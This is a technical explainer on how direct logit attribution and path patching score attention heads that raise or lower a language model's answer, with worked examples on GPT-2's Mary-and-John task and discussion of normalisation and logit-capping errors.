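# Direct logit attribution and path patching: finding the attention heads that raise or lower a language model's answer

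## What does it mean for an attention head to raise or lower an answer?

A language model such as GPT-2 continues a text one piece at a time by scoring every piece that could come next. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how parts of the network produce these scores. Much of its work concerns attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next word. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. On a given question, some heads raise the score of the correct answer relative to that of a wrong answer, and others lower it.

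Researchers find these heads mainly by two methods. Direct logit attribution combines a head's output with the model's final weights to measure how much that output alone raises or lowers the answer's score. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, and lets the change act only along chosen routes through the model. Both methods give each head a positive or negative number. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) calls heads with a clearly positive effect "writers" and heads with a clearly negative effect "cancellers". Older papers call the latter "negative heads". The meaning of the sign depends on how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, builds its answer.

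### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers in the case of Pythia-410M, one of the models that Han-yu Wang studied. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer of the model then takes the stream as input and adds something to it. No layer erases anything outright, though a later layer can add a vector that offsets an earlier one. At the last position, where the model makes its prediction, the stream therefore ends up as a plain sum:

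final stream = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formulas for each part. An attention head does two things. It first decides where to take information from. From the stream at the current position it computes a query vector, and from the stream at each position up to and including the current one a key vector. The match between query and key (their dot product, scaled and passed through a softmax) gives each position an attention weight, and the weights add up to one. Then the head decides what to pass on. Each position supplies a value vector, the head averages the values by their weights, and a matrix called the output projection converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the stream. In symbols, with α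 for the weight, v for the value at position j and W for the output projection:

head output = Σ αⱼ W vⱼ

Researchers say that a head "reads" from the positions with high weight and "writes" its output to the stream. The two steps are separate, so a head may put nearly all its weight on the word "Mary" and still lower the score of "Mary", because the output projection can turn the value found there into a vector that reduces that score.

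The MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feedforward layers) work on each position separately, and only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, mostly by dividing the vector by a measure of its size. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the normalised stream is the token's logit, its raw score before conversion into a probability. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, a logit splits into one term per component. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so the split is exact only if we hold the divisor at its value from the actual run.

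### The readout

The standard example is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang et al. (2022) built a large set of such sentences from 15 templates, varying the names, places and objects, and used them to study GPT-2 small. They called the task of predicting the missing name indirect object identification.

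To speak of raising or lowering an answer, one has to fix the number that goes up or down. That number is the readout, and here it is

logit(Mary) − logit(John).

Kevin Wang et al. measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences of this type. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of them, although the average probability of the correct name was 49%.

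The logit difference has a simple meaning in terms of probabilities. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum Z of all the exponentials, so that they add up to one:

log p(Mary) = logit(Mary) − log Z

log p(John) = logit(John) − log Z

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels log Z, so the logit difference equals the difference in log-probability. This holds for any two single tokens that are candidates for the same position, but not for a name that the tokeniser splits in two, because the second fragment comes from a separate prediction with its own Z. Kevin Wang et al. therefore used only single-token names.

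With natural logarithms, this difference is measured in nats. Each additional nat in favour of Mary multiplies the ratio of Mary's probability to John's by e, about 2.72, so a difference of 3.56 nats makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John.

Logits measure a component's effect more consistently than the probability of "Mary" does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. In logits, the same output counts for roughly the same amount each time. The logit difference also excludes whatever favours both names equally, such as a component that only makes names in general more likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly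 because it can reveal components with a negative effect.

A weakness of the logit difference is that it can grow either because Mary's logit rises or because John's falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage to a model can look like an improvement if it happens to lower a high-scoring wrong answer. They advise checking the two logits separately.

Each logit is a dot product with a token's unembedding vector, so the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit is a dot product with the "Mary" vector minus the "John" vector. That vector difference is the answer direction. A head raises the logit difference if its output has a positive dot product with the answer direction and lowers it if the dot product is negative, provided that later parts of the model don't change their outputs in response.

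### Direct, indirect and total effect

Later components usually do react. Suppose a model has a head A, a later head B, and the output. A writes a vector worth +2 nats for Mary. B takes in what A wrote and writes three quarters as much in the opposite direction, which is −1.5. Everything else in the model contributes +3, so the readout is 3.5. One can now remove A's output from one route or from both:

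| Where A's output is missing | B writes | Readout | What A was adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −1.5 | 3.5 | |
| On A's own route to the output | −1.5 | 1.5 | +2 (direct effect) |
| On the route through B | 0 | 5 | −1.5 (indirect effect) |
| On both routes | 0 | 3 | +0.5 (total effect) |

A's direct effect is its effect on the readout with B frozen. Its indirect effect is its effect on the readout through changes in B. The total effect is the change in the readout when A is removed and B responds as it normally would.

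The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from the statistics of cause and effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the drug's direct effect, researchers would give each patient the drug but hold their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, researchers would withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

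In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that this always holds in linear systems but can fail in others. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treatment cures the patient. Attention weights, MLPs and normalisation are all non-linear, so in a real transformer the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total.

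Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the scheme to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Their "drug" was an edit to the text, and individual neurons and attention heads took the place of the aspirin. In the prompt "The nurse said that", replacing "nurse" with "man" moved the ratio of p(he) to p(she) from about 0.14 to about 13. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man".

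"Indirect effect" has therefore come to mean two things. Vig and colleagues use it for the part of a text edit's effect that passes through a component, whatever route it takes afterwards. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) consider a change to the component itself, and its indirect effect is only the part that reaches the output through later components. A head that wrote straight to the output and influenced nothing else could have a large indirect effect under the first definition but would have none under the second. The table follows McGrath and colleagues, as does the usual meaning of a head's "direct effect".

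Under this definition, only a component that writes at the last position can have a direct effect. A head that acts at the second "John", for example, can influence the predicted word only if a later head carries its result to the last position. All of its influence is therefore indirect, however much the model depends on it.

### Changing a head's output

Measuring any of these effects requires replacing the head's normal output, and the replacement can come from a second prompt. Researchers pair a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, with a corrupted prompt that differs in the detail that determines the answer. In activation patching, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output. They then run it on the clean prompt, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and let all later layers compute as usual. The change in the readout reflects the head's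 total effect for that swap, because it includes how later components respond.

The copying can also go from clean to corrupted, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are asymmetric. Copying from corrupted into clean ("noising") tests whether the head's normal output is necessary, while copying from clean into corrupted ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two heads can supply "Mary" alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still supplies it, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising identifies each of them, but denoising one at a time identifies neither.

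The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and keeps both names in place, so it shows which heads respond to who is giving the drink. Kevin Wang et al. replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that the task depends on. A head that detects only that a person's name should come next would give much the same output on the original and corrupted prompts, so patching would miss it.

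Ablation does not need a paired prompt. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. Kevin Wang et al. object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may have come to depend on the head's average output as a constant, which zero ablation also removes. They found the results of zero ablation noisy. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for models that score text by human preference, likewise warns that zero ablation puts a network into states outside its normal range.

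Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant, so its result depends on that set. Kevin Wang et al. averaged over their three-name sentences for this reason. Every one of their original sentences repeats a name, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that some name was repeated.

### Writers and cancellers

For a given task and readout, a writer is a head whose direct effect supports the correct answer, and a canceller is a head whose direct effect opposes it, in both cases by more than a set minimum. Kevin Wang et al. had already found both supporting and opposing heads on the Mary and John sentences.

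Han-yu Wang (2026) defines both groups of heads "for a model, task, and readout", and a head's classification can change with the readout or the task. If a head adds 1 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", it counts as helpful when the readout is the "Mary" logit alone but has no effect on the difference between the two logits. Changing the task can also reverse the sign of a head's effect, because the head receives different input and its output is measured along a different answer direction.

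Han-yu Wang looked for the two groups among candidate function-vector heads. Todd, Li and colleagues identified such heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They took each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and inserted it into prompts with shuffled example answers. They then selected the heads that did most to restore the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs, and adding it to prompts with no examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks.

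The cancellers show that a head can help convey the task and still lower the task's correct answer. Their negative scores don't establish what they are for. Head A in the table has a direct effect of +2 nats, but the model loses only half a nat without it, so a positive score doesn't establish how much the model needs a head. These examples leave open when a signed score does show what a head does for the model.

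## How does direct logit attribution score a head?

Direct logit attribution needs only one ordinary run of the model. The researcher records each head's output at the last position and changes nothing inside the model, so scoring every head in GPT-2 small takes little more computation than making one prediction.

### From the logit lens to single heads

The method grew out of the "logit lens", which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens multiplies the residual stream after a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as though the model ended there. Applied to GPT-2, it gave nonsense in some of the earliest layers, then words of a plausible kind, and then something close to the final prediction, often long before the last layer. After "model with 175", for example, an early prediction was "million".

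The algebra for single heads comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). An attention layer is usually described as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which shows that the layer's output is the sum of separate head outputs. They then expanded small attention-only models into sums of paths from an input token to the logits. One path runs from the last token's embedding straight to the unembedding, and it can only represent which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Other paths run through a single head. A model with one attention layer has no further paths, so each head affects the logits only through its direct path. A deeper model also has paths through two or more heads.

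Direct logit attribution applies the logit lens to one head's output instead of the whole stream. The lens treats an unfinished stream as a prediction, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this fails on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, partly because features may be represented differently at different layers. Attribution of the final logits doesn't require treating an unfinished stream as a prediction, because an early head's output is still a term in the final stream and its projection is part of the readout. But since representations may differ between layers, an early head with a small score may still have written something important in a form that only a later layer converts into a preference for "Mary".

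### The formula

Let r be the final stream at the last position and u the answer direction. In a model with LayerNorm, the normalisation used in GPT-2, the readout is

readout = u · [γ ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / σ + β]

Here mean(r) is the average of the entries of r, which LayerNorm subtracts from each entry, and the scale σ is their standard deviation. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

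The stream is a sum of outputs, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Centring and gain therefore act on each output separately. Only σ depends on all of them together in a way that doesn't split. If we hold σ at its value from the actual run, a head that writes the vector h receives

score = u · [γ ⊙ (h − mean(h))] / σ

The same formula gives a score to each MLP layer and to the starting vector, which in GPT-2 combines the embedding of the last token with a vector for its position. Each attention layer may also add a bias vector that belongs to no particular head, and this gets its own score. The final β contributes the constant u · β. If the unembedding has a bias, it contributes the difference between its entries for the two tokens. These terms and the head scores add up exactly to the readout.

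The starting vector and the biases seldom matter much for a balanced set of prompts. In the Mary and John sentence, the last token is "to" whichever name is correct. Its embedding may contribute slightly more to the logit for "Mary" than for "John", but swapping the names in the prompt reverses the answer direction, so this contribution changes sign and keeps the same size, apart from differences in scale. MLP layers can respond to the names, so their terms don't cancel this way.

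We can also move the gain and the centring into the answer direction. To do this, we multiply u by γ entry by entry, subtract the average entry of the result, and divide by σ. Each head's score is then a single dot product with this adjusted direction. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe as the same operation without centring. It divides by the root mean square of the stream, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

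Han-yu Wang uses a variant that first subtracts the head's average output over the batch of prompts. Each prompt contains four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model has to label a fifth pair. A head that always writes the same vector in favour of "A" would score positively whenever "A" is correct and negatively whenever "B" is. Subtracting the average removes this fixed preference and leaves what the head writes in response to each prompt. Wang also checked that the head scores, together with the terms for MLPs, embeddings and biases, add up to the readout within 5%. This check would catch a missing term or a coding mistake, but it doesn't show that removing a head would change the readout by that head's score.

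### Two heads in three dimensions

Suppose the stream has three dimensions instead of hundreds, the answer direction is (2, −1, 0), and the scale is 2. We ignore the centring and set the gain to one to keep the arithmetic short.

Head A writes (1, 0, 1). Its score is

(2×1 − 1×0 + 0×1) / 2 = +1.0

Head B writes (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Its score is

(2×(−0.5) − 1×0.5 + 0×0) / 2 = −0.75

Head A raises the readout by 1 nat and head B lowers it by 0.75, so together they raise it by 0.25. The third entry of A's output doesn't affect A's score, because the answer direction is zero there. A later head might still use that entry, and the entry also affects the size of the stream.

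Suppose the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John" are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which give the answer direction above, and a third name, "Anne", has the vector (3, 0, 1). The two heads then change the logits as follows.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" logit | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| "John" logit | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| "Anne" logit | +2.0 | −0.75 |
| "Mary" minus "John" | +1.0 | −0.75 |
| "Mary" minus "Anne" | −0.5 | +0.25 |

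Both heads' scores change sign when "Anne" replaces "John" as the alternative, even though Head A still writes the same vector. That vector raises the logit of "Mary" more than that of "John", but it raises the logit of "Anne" even more, so whether Head A is helpful depends on the alternative.

### One token or two

A logit affects the model's probabilities only relative to the other logits, so scoring heads on the "Mary" logit alone can mislead, even though it avoids choosing an alternative. For example, a component that adds 5 to every token's logit would score +5 for "Mary" without changing any probability.

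Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, remove this common part by subtracting the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the target token's. This corrects for a component that raises every token's logit, but not for one that raises the logits of all names. The two-token contrast corrects for both.

The contrast also discards information that some questions require. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) point out that completing the Mary and John sentence requires working out both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be. The difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits measures only the second, so it can miss a head that makes the model predict a name instead of "the".

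The contrast is safer for studying how the model chooses between two given answers, but explaining why either answer was a candidate requires further comparisons. Chughtai and colleagues therefore looked at whole sets of related words. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", they compared "basketball" with other sports and with other words connected to Bryant, such as "Lakers".

### Splitting a head's score by source token

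A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so its score splits further. With d for the adjusted answer direction and the other symbols as in the first section:

score = Σ αⱼ (d · W vⱼ)

Each term is the head's attention weight on a token multiplied by how much that token's projected value favours the correct answer. Suppose head A puts weight 0.8 on "Mary", where its projected value is (1.5, −0.5, 1), and weight 0.2 on "John", where it is (−1, 2, 1). The weighted sum is (1, 0, 1), as before. The "Mary" position contributes 0.8 × 1.75 = +1.4 to the score, and the "John" position contributes 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. We can't tell from the attention weights alone that the two positions have opposite effects, because attention weights are never negative.

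Chughtai and colleagues used this split to study how models recall facts. Their prompts had the form "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", with a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation ("is in the country of"), and their main model was Pythia-2.8B. They wrote the dataset by hand and kept only prompts for which the correct answer had one of the model's ten highest logits. For each relation, they compared how much of a head's score came from the subject tokens and how much from the relation tokens. If one source supplied more than ten times as much as the other on average, they named the head after that source, and they called the rest "mixed heads".

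Subject heads raise the logits of facts about the subject, whether or not those facts are relevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads raise many countries or many sports, mostly regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do some of both, and splitting their attribution by source token separates the two contributions. MLP layers, like relation heads, raised many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. The correct answer gets the highest logit because both subject heads and relation heads raise it. For example, heads that respond to the Colosseum raise "Italy", and so do heads that respond to "country".

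Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads and found no loss of performance on average, which supports the claim that these heads don't depend on the subject. The split needs more caution because it identifies a position, not the word originally there. By the middle layers, the stream at "country" may already hold information about the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this in mixed heads, which often favoured the correct answer even in the part of their score that came from the relation tokens. They warn that the split may mislead in longer texts, where models can store information at positions in between.

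In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the split to decide which heads to edit when a system instruction conflicts with a user's request, for example over the language of the reply. They scored each head on the logit of the model's first output token and compared the contributions from the two instructions. Where the user's text contributed more, they enlarged the head's value vectors at the system instruction and shrank those at the user's text. On one set of simple conflicts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

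Their derivation leaves out normalisation. Omitting the scale does little harm here, because the same positive number divides both contributions. Unless the gain has already been merged into the unembedding, omitting it could matter more, because it changes the relative weight of the dimensions. The improvement also depends on how later layers respond to the edited values, so it doesn't test the direct scores alone.

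### How large is the error from a fixed scale?

If a head disappears from the model, the final stream changes size, and normalisation then divides everything else by a different number. Direct logit attribution ignores this. Let s be the head's score and R the part of the readout that comes from the other outputs, leaving aside the constant bias terms. If removing the head changes the scale from σ to σ′ and nothing else reacts, the readout falls by

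s − R × (σ/σ′ − 1)

Suppose head A scores +1.0, everything else contributes R = 3, and removing A lowers the scale from 2 to 1.9. The other contributions then grow from 3 to about 3.16, so the readout falls by 0.84 instead of 1.0. For a single token's logit, R can be much larger, because it includes whatever the model adds to all tokens alike. With R = 30 and the same change in scale, removing a head that scores +1.0 would raise the token's logit by about 0.58, so the score would have the wrong sign as a prediction of the effect of removal.

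Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the discrepancy in GPT-2 small. They scored every attention head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They then subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded how much the logit changed. On average, the score differed from the measured change by 49% of the typical size of that change (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

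To confirm that normalisation was the cause, they made versions of GPT-2 without it. They replaced the changing scale with a fixed number in one normalisation layer at a time, training the model a little after each replacement so it could adapt. The resulting small model predicted text almost as well as the original, with a loss about 0.09 higher on one test set. Its discrepancy was 0%, as the algebra requires, compared with 58% for a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. The extra training alone therefore didn't explain the improvement.

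The 49% figure doesn't apply directly to contrasts such as "Mary" minus "John", because Baroni and colleagues scored single-token logits. In the formula, the error grows with R. When both names have high logits, most of the common part cancels in their difference, and R may be only a few nats. The error should therefore be smaller for a contrast, though how much smaller depends on the model and the prompts.

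Comparing heads within one prompt avoids part of the problem. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that the final scale is about the same for every head at a given step, so it affects the size of the scores but not their order. This is true of the scores, but their order can still be wrong as a prediction of what removing each head would do, because removing a head with a large output changes the scale more than removing one with a small output.

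Whether the discrepancy counts as an error depends on how one defines a direct effect. Baroni and colleagues include the change in scale, so for them direct logit attribution only approximates the direct effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) excludes it by holding the scale constant when computing gradients, because it treats the growth of the other contributions after a removal as compensation that hides the missing component's importance. A fixed scale is suitable for measuring what a head contributed to the sum, but predicting the output without that head requires recomputing the scale.

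Some components act almost entirely by changing the scale. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer write large vectors that affect all logits about equally, so they have almost no effect on any contrast while the scale is fixed. But these vectors also enlarge the stream, which shrinks all differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the top three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. This raised the loss of the original model but didn't change the loss of the version without normalisation. The experiment only tested neurons, but the algebra allows a head to have the same kind of effect.

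### Models with extra normalisation or capped logits

In GPT-2, each head's output enters the stream unchanged. Google's Gemma 2 models (2024) normalise the combined output of each attention layer, and the output of each MLP layer, before adding it to the stream. Each head therefore adds its output divided by the size of its whole layer's output and multiplied by a second learned gain. Scoring a head requires applying this step first, with that size fixed at its value from the run. Skipping the step gives the wrong vector, and the second gain can even change the sign of the score. Fixing the size is another approximation, because removing one head would change it and so rescale the other heads in that layer.

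Gemma 2 also caps its final logits. A raw logit z becomes c × tanh(z/c), with c set to 30, so no logit can go above 30 or below −30. The cap keeps the tokens in the same order but shrinks the differences between their logits. Raw logits of 20 for "Mary" and 15 for "John" become about 17.5 and 13.9, so the difference shrinks from 5 to about 3.6. Direct logit attribution splits the raw difference exactly into separate contributions, but the capped difference, which determines the ratio of the two probabilities, is not a sum of those contributions.

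The cap can also reverse the sign of a small effect. If the raw logits for "Mary" and "John" start at 20 and 15, a head that adds 1.0 to the first and 0.9 to the second scores +0.1. After the cap, "Mary" gains about 0.65 and "John" about 0.70, because the curve is flatter at 20 than at 15, so the head slightly lowers the final difference. For models with a cap, researchers should report which logits they scored and check small effects on the capped logits.

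### Adding the effects that pass through later layers

Even if normalisation were handled perfectly, the score would leave out everything a head does by changing the input of later layers. For example, direct logit attribution gives one head in the first section's model a score of +2 nats, which is its direct effect, although its total effect is only +0.5 nats because a later head counteracts it.

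*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks the omissions by how much they matter for heads in early layers. Later MLP layers matter most. If a head's output points towards the correct answer only after an MLP has transformed it, no direct projection will find it. Later attention heads come second, since they can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. If they cancel it, the direct score can have the opposite sign to the earlier head's overall effect. The changing scale matters least.

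The paper adds that a learned linear correction could in principle account for the scale and for later attention, but not for MLPs. This seems to overstate what a linear correction can do for attention. If a later head's attention weights stay fixed, its output depends linearly on what earlier heads wrote into the values it reads. But an earlier head can also change the later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends. The softmax makes that effect non-linear, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of interaction.

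*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents ALTI-Logit, a method that traces contributions to the logit back to the tokens of the prompt. It starts with the split by source position and adds up the heads in each layer to find how much each position contributes to the logit through that layer. Because earlier layers have mixed information between positions, the method then estimates what share of each position's stream comes from each original token. To do this, it builds a table of shares for each layer, with each position's shares adding up to one, and multiplies the tables together. It then divides each position's contribution among the original tokens according to the resulting shares.

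Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues illustrate this with a prediction of the word "time". Two positions contribute 10 and 4 to its logit. The token "upon" makes up half of the stream at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its contribution to the logit is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

The tests of ALTI-Logit used sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that should decide the answer. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb must agree with "report", and ALTI-Logit attributed GPT-2 small's preference for "has" over "have" to that word. Across several grammatical tests, the Mary and John task and models from three families, its rankings matched the expected words better than those of methods based on gradients or on deleting words. A simpler version, which assumes that each position still holds only its own token, did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit did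 better where the deciding word was far from the prediction.

Agreement with grammar is indirect evidence, because a model could choose the right verb in some other way, and a faithful explanation would then score badly. ALTI-Logit shows which words supplied the information that late layers turned into logits, but it doesn't score the early heads that moved that information. It also doesn't trace the contributions of MLP layers back to the words.

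Chen and colleagues address the first of these limits with a method called UNPACK. It starts with the direct score of every component and passes each score backwards. For a head, it divides the score first among the positions the head attended to, then among the earlier components whose outputs made the head attend there. For an MLP, it divides the score among neurons, then among the earlier components that activated them. This repeats until all of the score reaches the embeddings. UNPACK requires one run of the model and no interventions.

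On 100 Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK ranked the correct name as the most important token in 97%. It also recovered all three tested connections between groups of heads, which Kevin Wang et al. had found by intervention. These results are encouraging, though the task's answer was already known. The method still depends on rules for dividing the credit, and Chen and colleagues compare six versions. In the basic version, only the first step accounts for whether a value favours the answer. Deeper steps through attention divide credit by attention weight, which has no sign. The method also limits how far credits can grow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, as happens when a writer and a canceller act on the same answer.

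*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also scores a model's components, by propagating a target logit through the model, but reports that its method misses heads that suppress an answer, such as the negative heads on the Mary and John task. The paper attributes this to stopping at logits instead of probabilities. That cannot be the whole reason, since direct logit attribution also stops at logits and still gives head B a score of −0.75. Across 1,024 heads, the rank correlation between the method's scores and the results of activation patching was 0.39. The paper attributes this modest figure to the roughly 900 heads whose effects were negligible, and whose order is therefore mostly noise.

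Gradients can also be used to include the effects of later layers. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient of the readout with respect to an activation by the difference between that activation on the clean and corrupted prompts. This covers every later route, but only as a linear estimate of how the model would respond. Researchers had suspected that normalisation was a main cause of the method's errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 Mary-and-John prompts, applying the method to the whole residual stream before each layer, and found that it was no more accurate in the model without normalisation. The errors probably come from other non-linear parts of the network. Patching the activation and rerunning the later layers avoids the linear estimate but requires a separate run for each replacement.

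## How does path patching measure a head's direct effect?

Activation patching replaces one head's output and recomputes every later layer, so it measures the head's total effect. Kevin Wang et al. introduced path patching to isolate the part of that effect that doesn't pass through another head. They replace one head's output, hold every other head at its original output, and measure how the readout changes.

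Heimersheim and Nanda use two cases to explain when measuring the direct effect matters. In the first, head A affects the answer only because a later head B reads A's output. In the second, A writes to the answer itself, and B also reads A's output and then strengthens or offsets it. Activation patching can show an effect for both heads in either case, but path patching from A to the output shows an effect only in the second.

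### Four runs of the model

The method of Kevin Wang et al. starts with two prompts. The original prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the new prompt has three unrelated names in the same sentence. The researcher also chooses a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver, which is the place where the head's effect should arrive. The receiver can be the final residual stream, or the query, key or value input of a later head. The algorithm then takes four runs:

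1. Run the model on the new prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the new prompt, and hold every other head at its saved output from the original prompt. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute from the altered stream. Save the value that the receiver would now get.
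4. Run it on the original prompt once more. Give the receiver the saved value, let everything after it compute as usual, and record the logit difference.

Step 3 isolates the sender's direct effect by holding the other heads fixed. Otherwise, the sender's new output would change the outputs of later heads, and the measurement would include the effects of those changes. In the first section's model, holding B fixed gives A's direct effect of +2 instead of its total effect of +0.5.

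We measure a head's direct effect on the answer by choosing the final stream at the last position as the receiver. Only the last normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so step 4 just turns the saved stream into logits.

If the receiver is a later head's query, that head can change where it attends in step 4, and all the components that follow can change in response. The result combines the sender's direct effect on the receiver with the receiver's total effect on the answer. Kevin Wang et al. used this to work backwards through GPT-2 small, starting with the heads that act on the logits, then finding heads that change where those heads attend, and continuing towards the input. At each step they averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

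### From one head to sets of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. If we give each appearance its own label, we can feed each path a different prompt:

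output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Using the new prompt for x₃ alone changes what f₁ receives from f₀ but not what f₀ sends directly to the output. For a large model, the same relabelling amounts to copying every part of the network that feeds into more than one later part. Kevin Wang et al. measure a head's direct effect by using the new prompt on every path that runs through the head and passes through no other head after it.

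Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the technique to test explanations. The researcher lists the paths that an explanation treats as important, feeds a different prompt to all the others, and checks how much the output changes. If the list is right, it should change little. Their score compares this change with the change from replacing the prompt on every path:

proportion explained = 1 − (change with only the unimportant paths patched) / (change with all paths patched)

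Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to two "induction heads" in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Induction heads continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, they make "athan" more likely. The standard explanation is that an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. Here the baseline was patching all paths through the two heads. The paths in the standard explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. This rose to 73.5% after the researchers added paths through other first-layer heads and through several recent tokens, and allowed for one head's general tendency to repeat earlier words.

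A high score doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. If a group of identical heads determines an answer by majority, a list with just over half of them can score 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the test also treats a set of paths as unimportant when their effects roughly cancel. Patching a head that raises the answer together with one that lowers it by a similar amount could therefore leave both out of the explanation, so we have to patch one head at a time to find them.

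### Direct effects that run through MLPs

In path patching as Kevin Wang et al. define it, a direct effect can pass through MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

Suppose a head writes +1.0 nat in favour of "Mary" on the original prompt and nothing on the new one. A later MLP reads the head's output and writes −0.4 in response. Attribution gives the head +1.0, but path patching gives it +0.6, because removing the head's output also removes the MLP's −0.4. If the MLP wrote −1.4 instead, path patching would give the head −0.4 and count it as a canceller, while attribution would still count it as a writer.

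The MLPs may be more than a minor correction. Kevin Wang et al. found that GPT-2 small still did well on the task when they knocked out any single MLP other than the first, but could no longer do it when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. The two measures could therefore differ noticeably, though these results don't establish how much of any one head's effect passes through MLPs.

The possible difference is largest for early heads, which have the most MLPs after them. In GPT-2, even a head in the last layer has one MLP after it, because each layer applies its MLP after its attention heads. In the Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation follows a head in the last layer.

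### When the two methods agree exactly

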